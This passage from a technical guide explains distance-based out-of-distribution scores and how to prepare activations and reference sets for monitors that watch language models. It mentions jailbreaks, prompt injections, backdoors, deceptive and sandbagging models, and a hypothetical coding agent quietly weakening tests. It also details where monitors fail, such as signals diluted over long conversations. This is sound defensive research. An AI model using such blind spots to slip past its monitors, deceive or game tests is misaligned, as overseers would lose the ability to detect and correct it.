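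Ren and colleagues ran one of their tests on CLINC, a collection of written user requests sorted by intent. The detector had to pick out requests that matched none of the listed intents. On activations from BERT, an early language model, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative version 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the intents, plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. They suspect that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes. A monitored language model was not trained to sort its reference conversations into classes, so the result before fine-tuning is probably more relevant.

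This method doesn't work when the reference set is a single class, because the two Gaussians are then the same and the difference is always zero. To use it in a one-class monitor, the builder can either divide the reference set into categories, such as types of task, or fit the pooled Gaussian to a second, broader collection of conversations.

### Nearest-neighbor distance

A single Gaussian can fail badly when the reference set contains separate groups. For example, a service's reference activations might form two equally large, tight clusters on a line, one around −5 and the other around 5. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 5. An input at 0 therefore has a one-class Mahalanobis distance of zero, while every reference example has a distance of about 1. The monitor rates this input as more normal than every reference example, even though none of them is near it.

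The midpoint is about 5 units from its nearest reference examples, while reference examples are a small fraction of a unit from their own neighbors, so nearest-neighbor distance flags the input that the Gaussian missed. Class-based Mahalanobis distance would also flag it, but only if someone had labeled the two clusters.

The standard version for neural networks comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They tested the features of each class in an image classifier for normality, and the test rejected it. Their method avoids the assumption:

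1. Run the reference examples through the network and divide each feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1. Store them.
2. Do the same for the new input and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
3. Sort the distances. The k-th smallest is the score.
4. Set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of in-distribution data, typically 95%. This step uses no OOD examples.

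The data for the last step should not be the stored examples, because each of those is its own nearest neighbor at distance zero.

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. Two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them are √(2 − 2 cos θ) apart, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45 and a similarity of 0.5 gives a distance of 1. In the two-cluster example, the midpoint would have no score after this step, because it is a vector of length zero and has no direction. The step was essential for the image classifiers, because familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, which put the familiar images farther from one another. Without the division, the share of OOD images that the detector missed on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher.

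#### Choosing k and the size of the reference set

With k = 1, a single bad conversation in the reference set would make every similar conversation look normal. With a larger k, a conversation looks normal only if the reference set contains several like it. But if k is too large, ordinary conversations from small groups can look anomalous. For example, if only 30 reference conversations are in German and k is 50, at least 20 of a new German conversation's 50 nearest neighbors will be in other languages, so it may get a high score even if the request is ordinary.

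Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 images per class. The best k shrank in proportion to the reference set, falling from 1,000 to 10 when they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features. The average distance to the k nearest neighbors worked about as well as the distance to the k-th.

Keeping only 1% of the reference images reduced accuracy very little. On a model trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, the share of missed OOD images rose from 38.5% to 39.2%. On an ordinarily trained model, it was about 54% with either the full set or the 1% sample. A random 1% of ImageNet still contains about ten images of every class, but reducing a monitor's reference set to 1% could remove a rare kind of conversation entirely.

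Nearest-neighbor search needs more memory as the reference set grows. A hundred thousand activations of 5,120 numbers take up about 2 gigabytes, and searching all of them takes about 20 times as many multiplications as Mahalanobis distance. The search takes fewer multiplications than Mahalanobis distance when there are fewer stored examples than dimensions. In the ImageNet experiments by Sun and colleagues, classifying an image took 7.0 milliseconds, and adding a search through the full training set raised that to 10.3 milliseconds. Their implementation of Mahalanobis distance, which checked 1,000 class means, took 35.8 milliseconds.

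#### Sparse regions and high dimensions

Nearest-neighbor distance can be used to estimate density without assuming a Gaussian. A ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbor contains k of the n reference examples. Its volume is c·rᵈ, where r is the distance to that neighbor, d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant that depends on d. The density near x is roughly k / (n·c·rᵈ), so a larger r means a lower density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r is equivalent to the best possible rule based on this estimate if OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. For a misbehavior monitor, this again assumes that misbehavior is spread evenly.

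The exponent d explains why the method struggles in high dimensions. In two dimensions, halving the density increases the distance r by 41%. In 5,120 dimensions, it increases r by only 0.014%, too little to notice among the random differences between examples. The effect is larger in practice because activations vary substantially in far fewer than 5,120 directions. But even with 50 effective dimensions, halving the density would increase r by only 1.4%.

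Sparse regions cause another kind of error. If the invoice conversations in a reference set are packed closely together and the legal conversations are spread out, an ordinary legal question can be farther from its nearest neighbors than a very strange invoice request is. Any threshold low enough to flag the invoice request would then also flag the legal question.

The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbors. A point's local density is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbors. If the distance to a neighbor is smaller than that neighbor's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbor, the larger distance is used, which keeps the density from becoming extremely large when points almost coincide. The factor is the average local density of the neighbors divided by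 that of the input, so a value near 1 means that the input is about as isolated as its neighbors are. If neighboring legal conversations are typically 1 unit apart, a new one at a distance of 1 from them gets a factor of about 1. If invoice requests are typically 0.1 apart, a new one at a distance of 1 gets about 10, although both inputs have the same nearest-neighbor distance.

Sun and colleagues tested the correction only once, on a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 model, and it did not help. The local outlier factor missed 40.1% of OOD images, while plain nearest-neighbor distance missed 11.1%. That model was trained to make its classes compact, which leaves less unevenness to correct, so the factor could still help with a reference set that mixes common and rare tasks.

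### Energy

The energy score stores no reference examples. It uses only the logits that a trained classifier gives to its K classes:

E(x) = −T log(exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T))

Here f₁ to f_K are the logits, and T is a constant called the temperature. A high energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) found that raising T above 1 made the score worse, so in practice T = 1. Computing the energy takes K exponentials and a logarithm, which is negligible.

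The energy score keeps information that softmax probabilities discard. Suppose a three-class classifier produces logits of 10, 0 and 0 for one input and 3, −7 and −7 for another. Each logit is 7 lower for the second input, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the top class a probability of 99.99% in both cases. The energies are −10 and −3, and only they show that there is much less evidence for any class in the second input. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was at least 99% confident about both a photograph like those in its training data and an image of a house number, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

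The formula comes from physics, where a state with lower energy is more probable. If each pair of input and label has the energy −f_y(x), the physical formula for the probability of a label is identical to softmax, and the energy of the input alone is E(x). Training raises the logit of the correct label, and Liu and colleagues argue that this lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so the score tracks their density. However, the training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy without changing the loss. In practice, trained networks tend to give familiar images lower energies, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

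The energy score fails most clearly when a classifier is confident and wrong. If an unfamiliar image strongly activates the features of a known class, the logit for that class is high and the energy is low. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score missed 33.0% of OOD images on average, compared with 51.0% for the highest softmax probability. On photographs of textures, the energy score still missed 52.8% and had a lower AUROC than the softmax score. Liu and colleagues reduced the average miss rate to 3.3% by fine-tuning the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of outside images, so this version of the method learns from examples of what to flag.

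#### Energy and language models

A guard model that labels conversations "safe" or "unsafe" is a classifier, so it has an energy score. The energy is about −9 whether the logits are 9 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe" or the reverse, so it doesn't measure harm. At best, a high energy would mean that neither label had much support, as with logits of 2 and −6, and that the guard's verdict deserves less trust. A builder could send such conversations to a reviewer. The image results are only a reason to try this, because the level of a guard's logits may depend on a conversation's length or format instead of its novelty.

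The monitored model also produces logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, and the energy formula can be applied to them. But the "classes" are now possible next tokens. If four tokens have logits of 10 and the rest are low enough to ignore, the energy is −11.4. If only one token has a logit of 10, it is −10. The energy depends on how high the top logits are and how many tokens have them, and it changes from one token to the next. Fluent instructions for a cyberattack may have high next-token logits throughout, while a harmless but unusual poem may not.

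Applying the energy formula to hidden activations is no safer. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) replaced the logits with the values in each layer of an image classifier. The best hidden layer beat the logits on far OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.912. But in some of the layers that performed well, OOD images had lower energy than familiar ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The paper used OOD labels to determine which direction worked for each layer. Without such labels, a monitor could use the right layer and still score OOD inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones.

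### Comparisons on images

In 2022, Sun and colleagues compared all three scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, setting each threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The figures below, from the conference version of their paper, are the shares of OOD images each score missed.

| OOD images | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 24.53% | 9.24% | 54.41% |
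| Scenes (LSUN) | 25.29% | 67.73% | 10.19% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 25.55% | 6.02% | 27.52% |
| Textures | 27.57% | 23.21% | 55.23% |
| Places | 50.90% | 83.50% | 42.77% |
| Average | 30.77% | 37.94% | 38.02% |

Nearest-neighbor distance had the best average across the five datasets but wasn't the best on any of them. Mahalanobis distance was the best on three and far behind on the other two. Nearest-neighbor distance had the better average because it never failed completely, which makes it a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what inputs to expect. A later version of the paper revises the nearest-neighbor average to 29.15%, with 27.97% for house numbers and 18.50% for LSUN, but the pattern is the same.

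Other experiments from the period produced a different ranking. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance missed 54.0% of OOD images and energy missed 73.6%, although their version of Mahalanobis distance, unlike energy, had settings to tune. On ImageNet with an ordinarily trained network, Sun and colleagues measured miss rates of 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance, 58.4% for energy and about 54% for nearest neighbors.

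Mahalanobis distance has done better in more recent comparisons, mostly because researchers now prepare the features differently. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 image models and found that scaling the features to unit length first consistently improved detection with this distance. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, then ran 21 detectors on eight image models with an unusually hard test set. The set is 655 images from ImageNet's own validation data that were found on inspection to show things outside all of its 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of these images that each score missed on four of the models, again with 95% of the familiar images accepted.

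| Model | Energy | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.5% | 83.5% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 70.5% |
| EVA02-L | 67.2% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 70.8% | 84.0% | 93.0% | 70.2% | 64.4% |

A form of Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features was the best of the 21 detectors on six of the eight models. Nearest-neighbor distance did worse than energy on all eight. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from nearly the best on EVA02-L to almost useless on DINOv3-7B, where relative Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features caught five times as many out-of-distribution images.

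Still, no score is consistently best. When Rozumnyi and colleagues ran EVA02-L on 14 other collections of OOD images, seven different detectors each had the lowest miss rate on at least one collection. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbor distance performed best among comparable methods in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on the same benchmark, no method is best on every dataset and results depend on the model that supplies the features. Both accounts can be true, because a method can lead on average and still lose on many datasets, as happened in 2022.

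These rankings are weak evidence about which distance to use in a language-model monitor. Results often vary more across models and datasets than across scores, and the image models come with class labels that a monitor's reference set usually lacks. One-class Mahalanobis distance is a reasonable first choice when the reference set covers one kind of task and has many more examples than the activations have dimensions. Nearest-neighbor distance suits a set with several separate groups better. Both use the same stored activations, so a builder can compute both and compare them on the service's own conversations.

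## Choosing and preparing the activations

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance both compare single vectors, but a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. The builder of a monitor has to reduce these to one or a few vectors per conversation, and any information lost in this step can't be recovered by the choice of distance.

### The source of the activations

Most monitors use the activations of the model they monitor, which can carry information that never appears in the text. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes relied on this. The alternative is to run a second model over the conversation and use its activations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer of a guard model, then computes the Mahalanobis distances from this average to the mean of the guard's safe training examples and to the mean of its unsafe ones. The smaller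 distance is the score. A high score means that the prompt resembles neither group, which is a reason to distrust the guard's verdict. The score can't detect a plan that the monitored model has not put into words, because the guard processes only the text.

How well a novelty score works also depends on the quality of the model. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted novelty scores to safe examples on six language models. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.843 and 0.914 on the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, but only 0.756 on the sixth, which had 1.5 billion. A supervised linear probe reached at least 0.972 on all six, so even the smallest model's activations contained useful information that Mahalanobis distance did not capture.

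Monitors usually read a layer's residual stream, but they can also read what the layer's attention or MLP block adds to it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared these options on chemical-domain requests with three models. Probes on the attention and MLP outputs beat residual-stream probes by 7% to 12% on a logarithmic version of AUROC. This may be because the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers added, which can obscure a small recent change. That problem would affect distance-based detectors at least as much as probes.

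### Layers

The last layer is often a poor choice for text, although it is easy to access. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found that it was rarely the best layer for detecting OOD text.

The best layer also depends on the misbehavior. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) examined four models with 28 to 48 layers. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) caused their largest anomalies in early layers, and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model has to process) in middle layers. Backdoors (behaviors trained into a model to appear only after a trigger) showed up in the later half, at a depth that differed between models. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a monitor on a single layer could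 miss a whole class of misbehavior.

Labeled examples make it easier to choose a layer. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a hallucination probe on every layer and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data. *TrajGuard* (2026) used a separate set of jailbreaks to select eight layers. A builder without examples of misbehavior can't do either, and one with only a few risks choosing a layer that suits only those examples. Guessing is also risky, because Guglielmo and Masana found image-classifier layers in which unfamiliar inputs scored as more familiar than the reference data.

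Min and colleagues avoid the choice by using every layer:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's. The difference is what the next layer added.
2. For each number in this difference, subtract its mean over 200 acceptable prompts and divide by its standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
3. Standardize each layer's score so that all layers have the same scale.
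4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the list of layer scores from its mean.

The last step can detect a weak anomaly that spans several layers, but it can also dilute a strong one in a single layer. For one backdoor in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989. The combined score still missed 10% of the triggered prompts, at a threshold setting that flagged an average of 15.7% of clean prompts for that model.

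### Token positions

Many monitors use the last token of the prompt, because the model starts its answer from that position. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares this with averaging over all the prompt's tokens and chooses between them separately for each layer, since deeper models may spread a signal over many positions. In the hallucination probes of *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, the last token beat the average by 0.04 to 0.24 AUROC on four models. Neither choice is reliably better across tasks.

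A monitor that reads only the prompt's activations can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. To detect misbehavior that starts later, such as an agent finding a way to cheat thirty steps into a task, a monitor needs activations from the response.

The activation at a single position is also sensitive to incidental details of wording. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo changes the activation sharply at the misspelled token and much less at the tokens after it. Probes that combined several positions lost at most half a percentage point of performance to local typos, but about 3.8 points when the changes were spread across the prompt. For single-position probes, the paper's best remedy was to append extra tokens in a separate branch of the computation and read the activation there, which left a loss of 0.6 points. A distance score may need such a remedy even more, because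 it is computed without labels that would mark typos as harmless.

### Averaging and attention pooling

Averaging activations over tokens produces a vector of the same size for any conversation, but it dilutes the effect of short passages. If the activations of m out of n tokens shift by Δ, the average shifts by only (m/n)Δ.

Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens shifts its activations by 20 units in a direction where the averages of ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of 1. In a conversation of 500 tokens, the passage moves the average by 2 standard deviations, which a monitor might notice. In a conversation of 19,000 tokens, the median length in the data for the Beam monitor, the same passage moves it by only 0.05 standard deviations.

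Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations. If each benign token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for a benign conversation of 500 tokens and 85% for one of 19,000. Scoring fixed-length windows makes the scores comparable, if the reference set also consists of such windows.

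The first token can distort an average too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at one token position, which in many models is the first. These values change little between inputs. If one of the first token's coordinates has a value of 8,000, it adds 80 to the average of a 100-token prompt and 8 to that of a 1,000-token prompt, so that coordinate of the average mainly reflects the prompt's length. Leaving the first token out of the average is an easy precaution.

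Averaging can also cancel out the differences between familiar and unfamiliar sequences. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every sequence has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. The familiar sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while the unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them, even though the individual tokens are easy to tell apart.

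Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a direction w, a token with activation z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β is a constant. For each of many directions, the method takes the difference between the sequence's weighted average and the same average over all the reference tokens. The score is the sum of the squared differences. Training uses only reference sequences and adjusts the directions to make these differences small, with a penalty that keeps w from shrinking to zero. When β is 0, every token has the same weight, and if there are as many directions as dimensions, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

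If 99 tokens have a projection w·z of 0 and one has a projection of 10, the plain average is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the unusual token gets 60% of the weight and the pooled value is 6. But this weight also shrinks as the number of tokens grows, and among 19,000 tokens it would be less than 1%.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using text from its training data, the Pile, as the reference. The table gives the AUROC for five kinds of OOD text. The two distances use plain averages.

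| OOD text | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |

With averaged features, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on 4chan posts, placing them closer to the reference mean than Pile texts in about 65% of comparisons. Attention pooling corrected the ranking, but the improvement was small at a usable threshold. With 95% of the Pile texts accepted, attention pooling still missed 88.3% of the 4chan posts, compared with 92.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

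The learned directions could account for part of the improvement, but Hofmann and colleagues also ran a separate test on a news-summarization model in which they changed only β. The mean AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.841 with β = 0, the plain average, and 0.990 with β = 0.25, which is good evidence that pooling matters. In their main comparisons, though, they chose β and the number of directions by testing on auxiliary outlier texts, which a builder with only reference data would not have. The OOD texts were also unusual in source and subject, so the results don't show that attention pooling finds misbehavior. Trained probes use similar methods, and Kramár and colleagues mention both attention and moving averages.

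### Vector length and normalization

Mahalanobis distance can be misleading even for a well-chosen vector if the vector's length varies too much. Across a reference set with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average squared distance from the mean is exactly d, the number of dimensions. A vector of zeros has a squared distance of μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which can be much smaller. If d is 1,024 and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is 300, an input whose activations are close to zero looks more normal than a typical reference example.

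Müller and Hein showed the effect of feature scale by multiplying the features of OOD images by a constant in an image model, SwinV2-B. When they doubled the features, the detector flagged every OOD image. When they halved the features or replaced them with zeros, it classified every one as in-distribution.

This happens because a Gaussian fits the features poorly. In many dimensions, a Gaussian produces vectors of nearly equal length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. The model's features varied far more in length, both within a class and between classes. Because one covariance matrix is fitted to short and long vectors together, short vectors fall well inside the fitted distribution and long ones fall outside it, whether or not they are familiar.

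The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input's vector. On 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, it reduced the average share of missed OOD images from 42.5% to 34.9%. Detection improved for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and their feature lengths already varied little.

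The method also fixed failures on synthetic images. The tests covered 17 kinds of image, such as noise and plain colors, and a model failed a test if at least 10% of the images were accepted as familiar. Three models failed 5, 10 and 14 tests with the unnormalized distance, but all three passed every test with unit-length features.

Normalization discards length even when length is informative. For language models, that may be a small loss, because most current designs rescale the residual stream before each block uses it, so later blocks depend mainly on its direction. Very large coordinates are a bigger problem. Suppose activations have 5,120 coordinates of typical size 1, except for one that is always 1,000. Two such activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.995 even if all their other coordinates are unrelated. After scaling to unit length, they are only 0.10 apart, compared with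 about 1.41 without the large coordinate. Nearest-neighbor distance would then have very little range for separating inputs.

The size of extreme activations varies by model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. A builder should therefore inspect the coordinates and standardize or remove extreme ones before scaling the vectors. Plain Mahalanobis distance doesn't need the standardization, because rescaling a coordinate changes its deviation and its standard deviation by the same factor.

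#### Choosing the normalization from reference data

Activations can also be scaled only partway to unit length. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) divide each vector z by ‖z‖^β (this β is unrelated to the one in attention pooling). A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives it unit length. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 100 and 400 become vectors of length 10 and 20, so the longer one is now twice the length of the shorter instead of four times.

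This is also a study of image models. It asks which properties of the familiar data predict how well Mahalanobis distance will work, and it finds two that are useful together:

- Local intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. If the data fill m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbors by about 2ᵐ. Janiak and colleagues estimate m from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbors.
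- The spectral slope, s, measures how quickly variance falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. They sort the variances within classes from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a few directions contain most of the variance.

Across models, a lower product m|s| was associated with better detection. To choose β for one model, Janiak and colleagues compute the product for values of β between −2 and 2 and take the β at its most pronounced turning point. This requires no OOD examples. On 12 models and five OOD datasets, the average miss rate was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with normalization to unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β.

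The extra 0.7 points are a small gain for the added work. The explanation is also incomplete, because low products are better when comparing models, but within a model the rule often selects a peak in the product. Computing the within-class slope also requires class labels, and the selection experiment did not test the one-class distance that an unlabeled reference set requires. For a language-model monitor, scaling activations to unit length is a reasonable default to compare with raw activations, and choosing β can wait until tests show that length matters.

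### Estimating the covariance from few examples

The covariance matrix has no inverse when a reference set has no more examples than dimensions. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues could not compute the relative Mahalanobis distance with fewer than 1,024 auxiliary examples.

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance S with a simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. If the estimated variances along three axes are 9, 3 and 0, then v is 4. With λ = 0.25, the variances become 7.75, 3.25 and 1. The third axis no longer causes a division by zero, and a deviation of 2 along it adds 4 to the squared distance.

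The Ledoit–Wolf method uses only the data to estimate the λ that minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix. At λ = 1, all directions have the same variance, and Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance. A monitor described as using Mahalanobis distance may therefore be no different from one that uses Euclidean distance. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) had 150 rows of data with only six features, many of them with missing values, and the estimated λ was 0.79 in one test. The paper reports this value alongside its results, which is good practice.

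Extreme coordinates also interfere with shrinkage. If one coordinate has a variance of 1,000,000 and the other 5,119 have a variance of 1, the average variance is about 196. Even with λ = 0.1, shrinkage raises the variance of each ordinary coordinate from 1 to about 20, so deviations in them count for about a twentieth of what they should. Standardizing the coordinates before shrinkage prevents this.

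A more drastic remedy is to ignore correlations and estimate only the variance of each coordinate, as Min and colleagues do within each layer. Two hundred examples are enough for that. Min and colleagues then estimate a full covariance, with shrinkage, only for the 28 to 48 layer scores. Ignoring correlations within a layer hides unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two coordinates have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared distance of 8 when the correlation is ignored. With the full covariance, the squared distance is about 4 for (2, 2) and 160 for (2, −2).

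### Keeping fewer dimensions

Projection keeps only some directions, usually the principal components with the most variance, so that the covariance matrix can be inverted. With 1,000 examples and 50 components, the covariance is easy to estimate. *TrajGuard* combines projection with shrinkage.

Variance alone isn't enough to decide which directions to keep, because the discarded directions may hold the signal. Min and colleagues report that the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts. Janiak and colleagues found that in one of the image models they tested, a vision transformer, detection worked best with mainly low-variance directions. But keeping every direction can also hurt detection, since Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features add noise to the distance.

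Chen and colleagues instead choose dimensions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. A typical activation of 4,096 numbers becomes 16,384 features, with about 100 active. One of their methods groups the safe examples into clusters, keeps the features most often active on safe data, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster center. It beat Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.913 on Llama-3-8B, but did worse on Gemma 4-26B, with 0.856 against 0.901.

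That selection is a problem for safety work because it drops any feature that is never active on safe examples, even one that represents malware or deception. If such a feature later became active, that would be strong evidence of something new, but it would not directly change the score.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows how much the choice of directions can matter for trained probes. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was honest or deceptive, averaging the layer-15 activations over each response. They then tested the probes on other deception datasets, including one in which the model reports on insider trading and another in which it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms.

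Yoo and Skapars began with the 100 leading principal components of the training activations. Their "oracle" method selected components using labeled examples from the target dataset, while the probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. It needed only 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. A second method used no target data. A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that contrast would generalize. They kept the 19 components that received the highest observed rating twice.

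| Test dataset | All dimensions | 19 rated components | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The 19 components with the most variance did worse than the rated ones on both datasets. On a third dataset, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room to compare methods. The 78% is encouraging, but the experiment covers only one model, one layer and one training dataset, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the gain to expect elsewhere.

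The most useful lesson for distance scores is that a high-variance direction may be irrelevant. A builder could also ask a language model to describe the components of a reference set, then drop those that track format or topic. This requires no examples of misbehavior, but whether it helps a distance score is untested in these experiments. The score would still count a deviation toward honesty the same as one toward deception. The training data here also included deceptive responses, so the components could capture the contrast between honesty and deception. A reference set of only honest behavior may vary little in that direction, and projecting onto its leading components could remove the direction before the monitor computes any score.

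## Building the reference set

Every distance score is relative to a reference set, so a builder who chooses the examples also decides what the monitor treats as normal.

### Sources of reference examples

A builder has four main sources to choose from.

| Reference set | What tends to stand out | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data | Anything unlike a generic request, including the service's own formats and jargon | Harm phrased as an ordinary instruction |
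| The service's past traffic | New uses and sudden changes | Misbehavior that was already common |
| Conversations that reviewers approved | Behavior that reviewers rejected or never saw | Harm that reviewers missed |
| Labeled safe and unsafe examples | Resemblance to the labeled harm | Harm unlike any of the labels |

General instruction data is free and available before a service has any users. Ganguly and colleagues built their safe set in equal parts from three public instruction collections, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. These collections cover general requests to assistants, so an agent that reads long invoice tables after a 2,000-word system prompt would look unlike all of this data, even when it behaved well. Ganguly and colleagues took their safe test prompts from a held-out part of the same collections, so their reported false positive rates don't cover this situation.

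People or other models wrote the answers in instruction collections, and the monitored model may represent their writing differently from its own. If the monitor reads activations from the response, the builder can avoid this mismatch by keeping only the prompts and having the monitored model answer them.

Past traffic has the right formats, languages and lengths, but it also includes any misbehavior that was already happening. If a coding agent has been weakening tests in 3% of its sessions, the reference set will include those sessions as examples of normal behavior. The monitor would then probably miss this habit, though it could detect a new one.

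Reviewers can remove such sessions, but they can read only a small part of the traffic and approve only behavior they can judge. Some experiments restrict the trusted set to questions easy enough that people can check the answers, so a harder question may look novel only because it is hard.

Ganguly and colleagues report two tests that suggest the quality of the safe set matters. In the first, they used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset of paired responses, with the preferred responses as the safe set and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance, which they attribute to lists of profanities in the safe set. In the second, they used a properly curated safe set, and their system detected a jailbreak called HILL, which disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. However, the harmful examples also differed between the tests. Preferred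 and rejected responses in hh-rlhf are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the first test would have been hard even with a clean safe set.

### kNNGuard and the two-class bank

The fourth source, a bank of labeled safe and unsafe examples, is the basis of a guardrail that Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, built from the activations of an ordinary language model. It trains nothing. In the standard configuration, the bank holds 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, and the method works as follows:

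1. Put a system prompt in front of each example that asks the model to classify it. Run each example through the model once and store the last token's activation at nine evenly spaced layers.
2. At each layer, standardize every coordinate with the bank's mean and standard deviation, then scale each vector to unit length.
3. Compute a separation ratio J for each layer. This is the squared distance between the safe and unsafe means, divided by the spread within the two classes. A layer's weight is proportional to exp(J), so a layer with a J of 1 counts 1.65 times as much as one with a J of 0.5.
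4. Prepare a new prompt in the same way and find its 13 nearest examples at each layer by cosine distance. Each unsafe neighbor votes 1 and each safe neighbor votes 0, with a weight of one divided by its distance. The weighted average of the votes is the layer's score, and the weighted average over layers is the activation score.
5. Repeat the vote with vectors from a sentence-embedding model, a small separate network that turns a text into a single vector.
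6. Combine the two scores. The confidence of each is its distance from 0.5. If one is more confident by over 0.1, use it alone. Otherwise, average the two in proportion to their confidence.

An activation score of 0.9 and an embedding score of 0.6 have confidences of 0.4 and 0.1, so the result is 0.9. Scores of 0.7 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.2 and 0.15, which are close enough to average the scores, and the result is 0.55.

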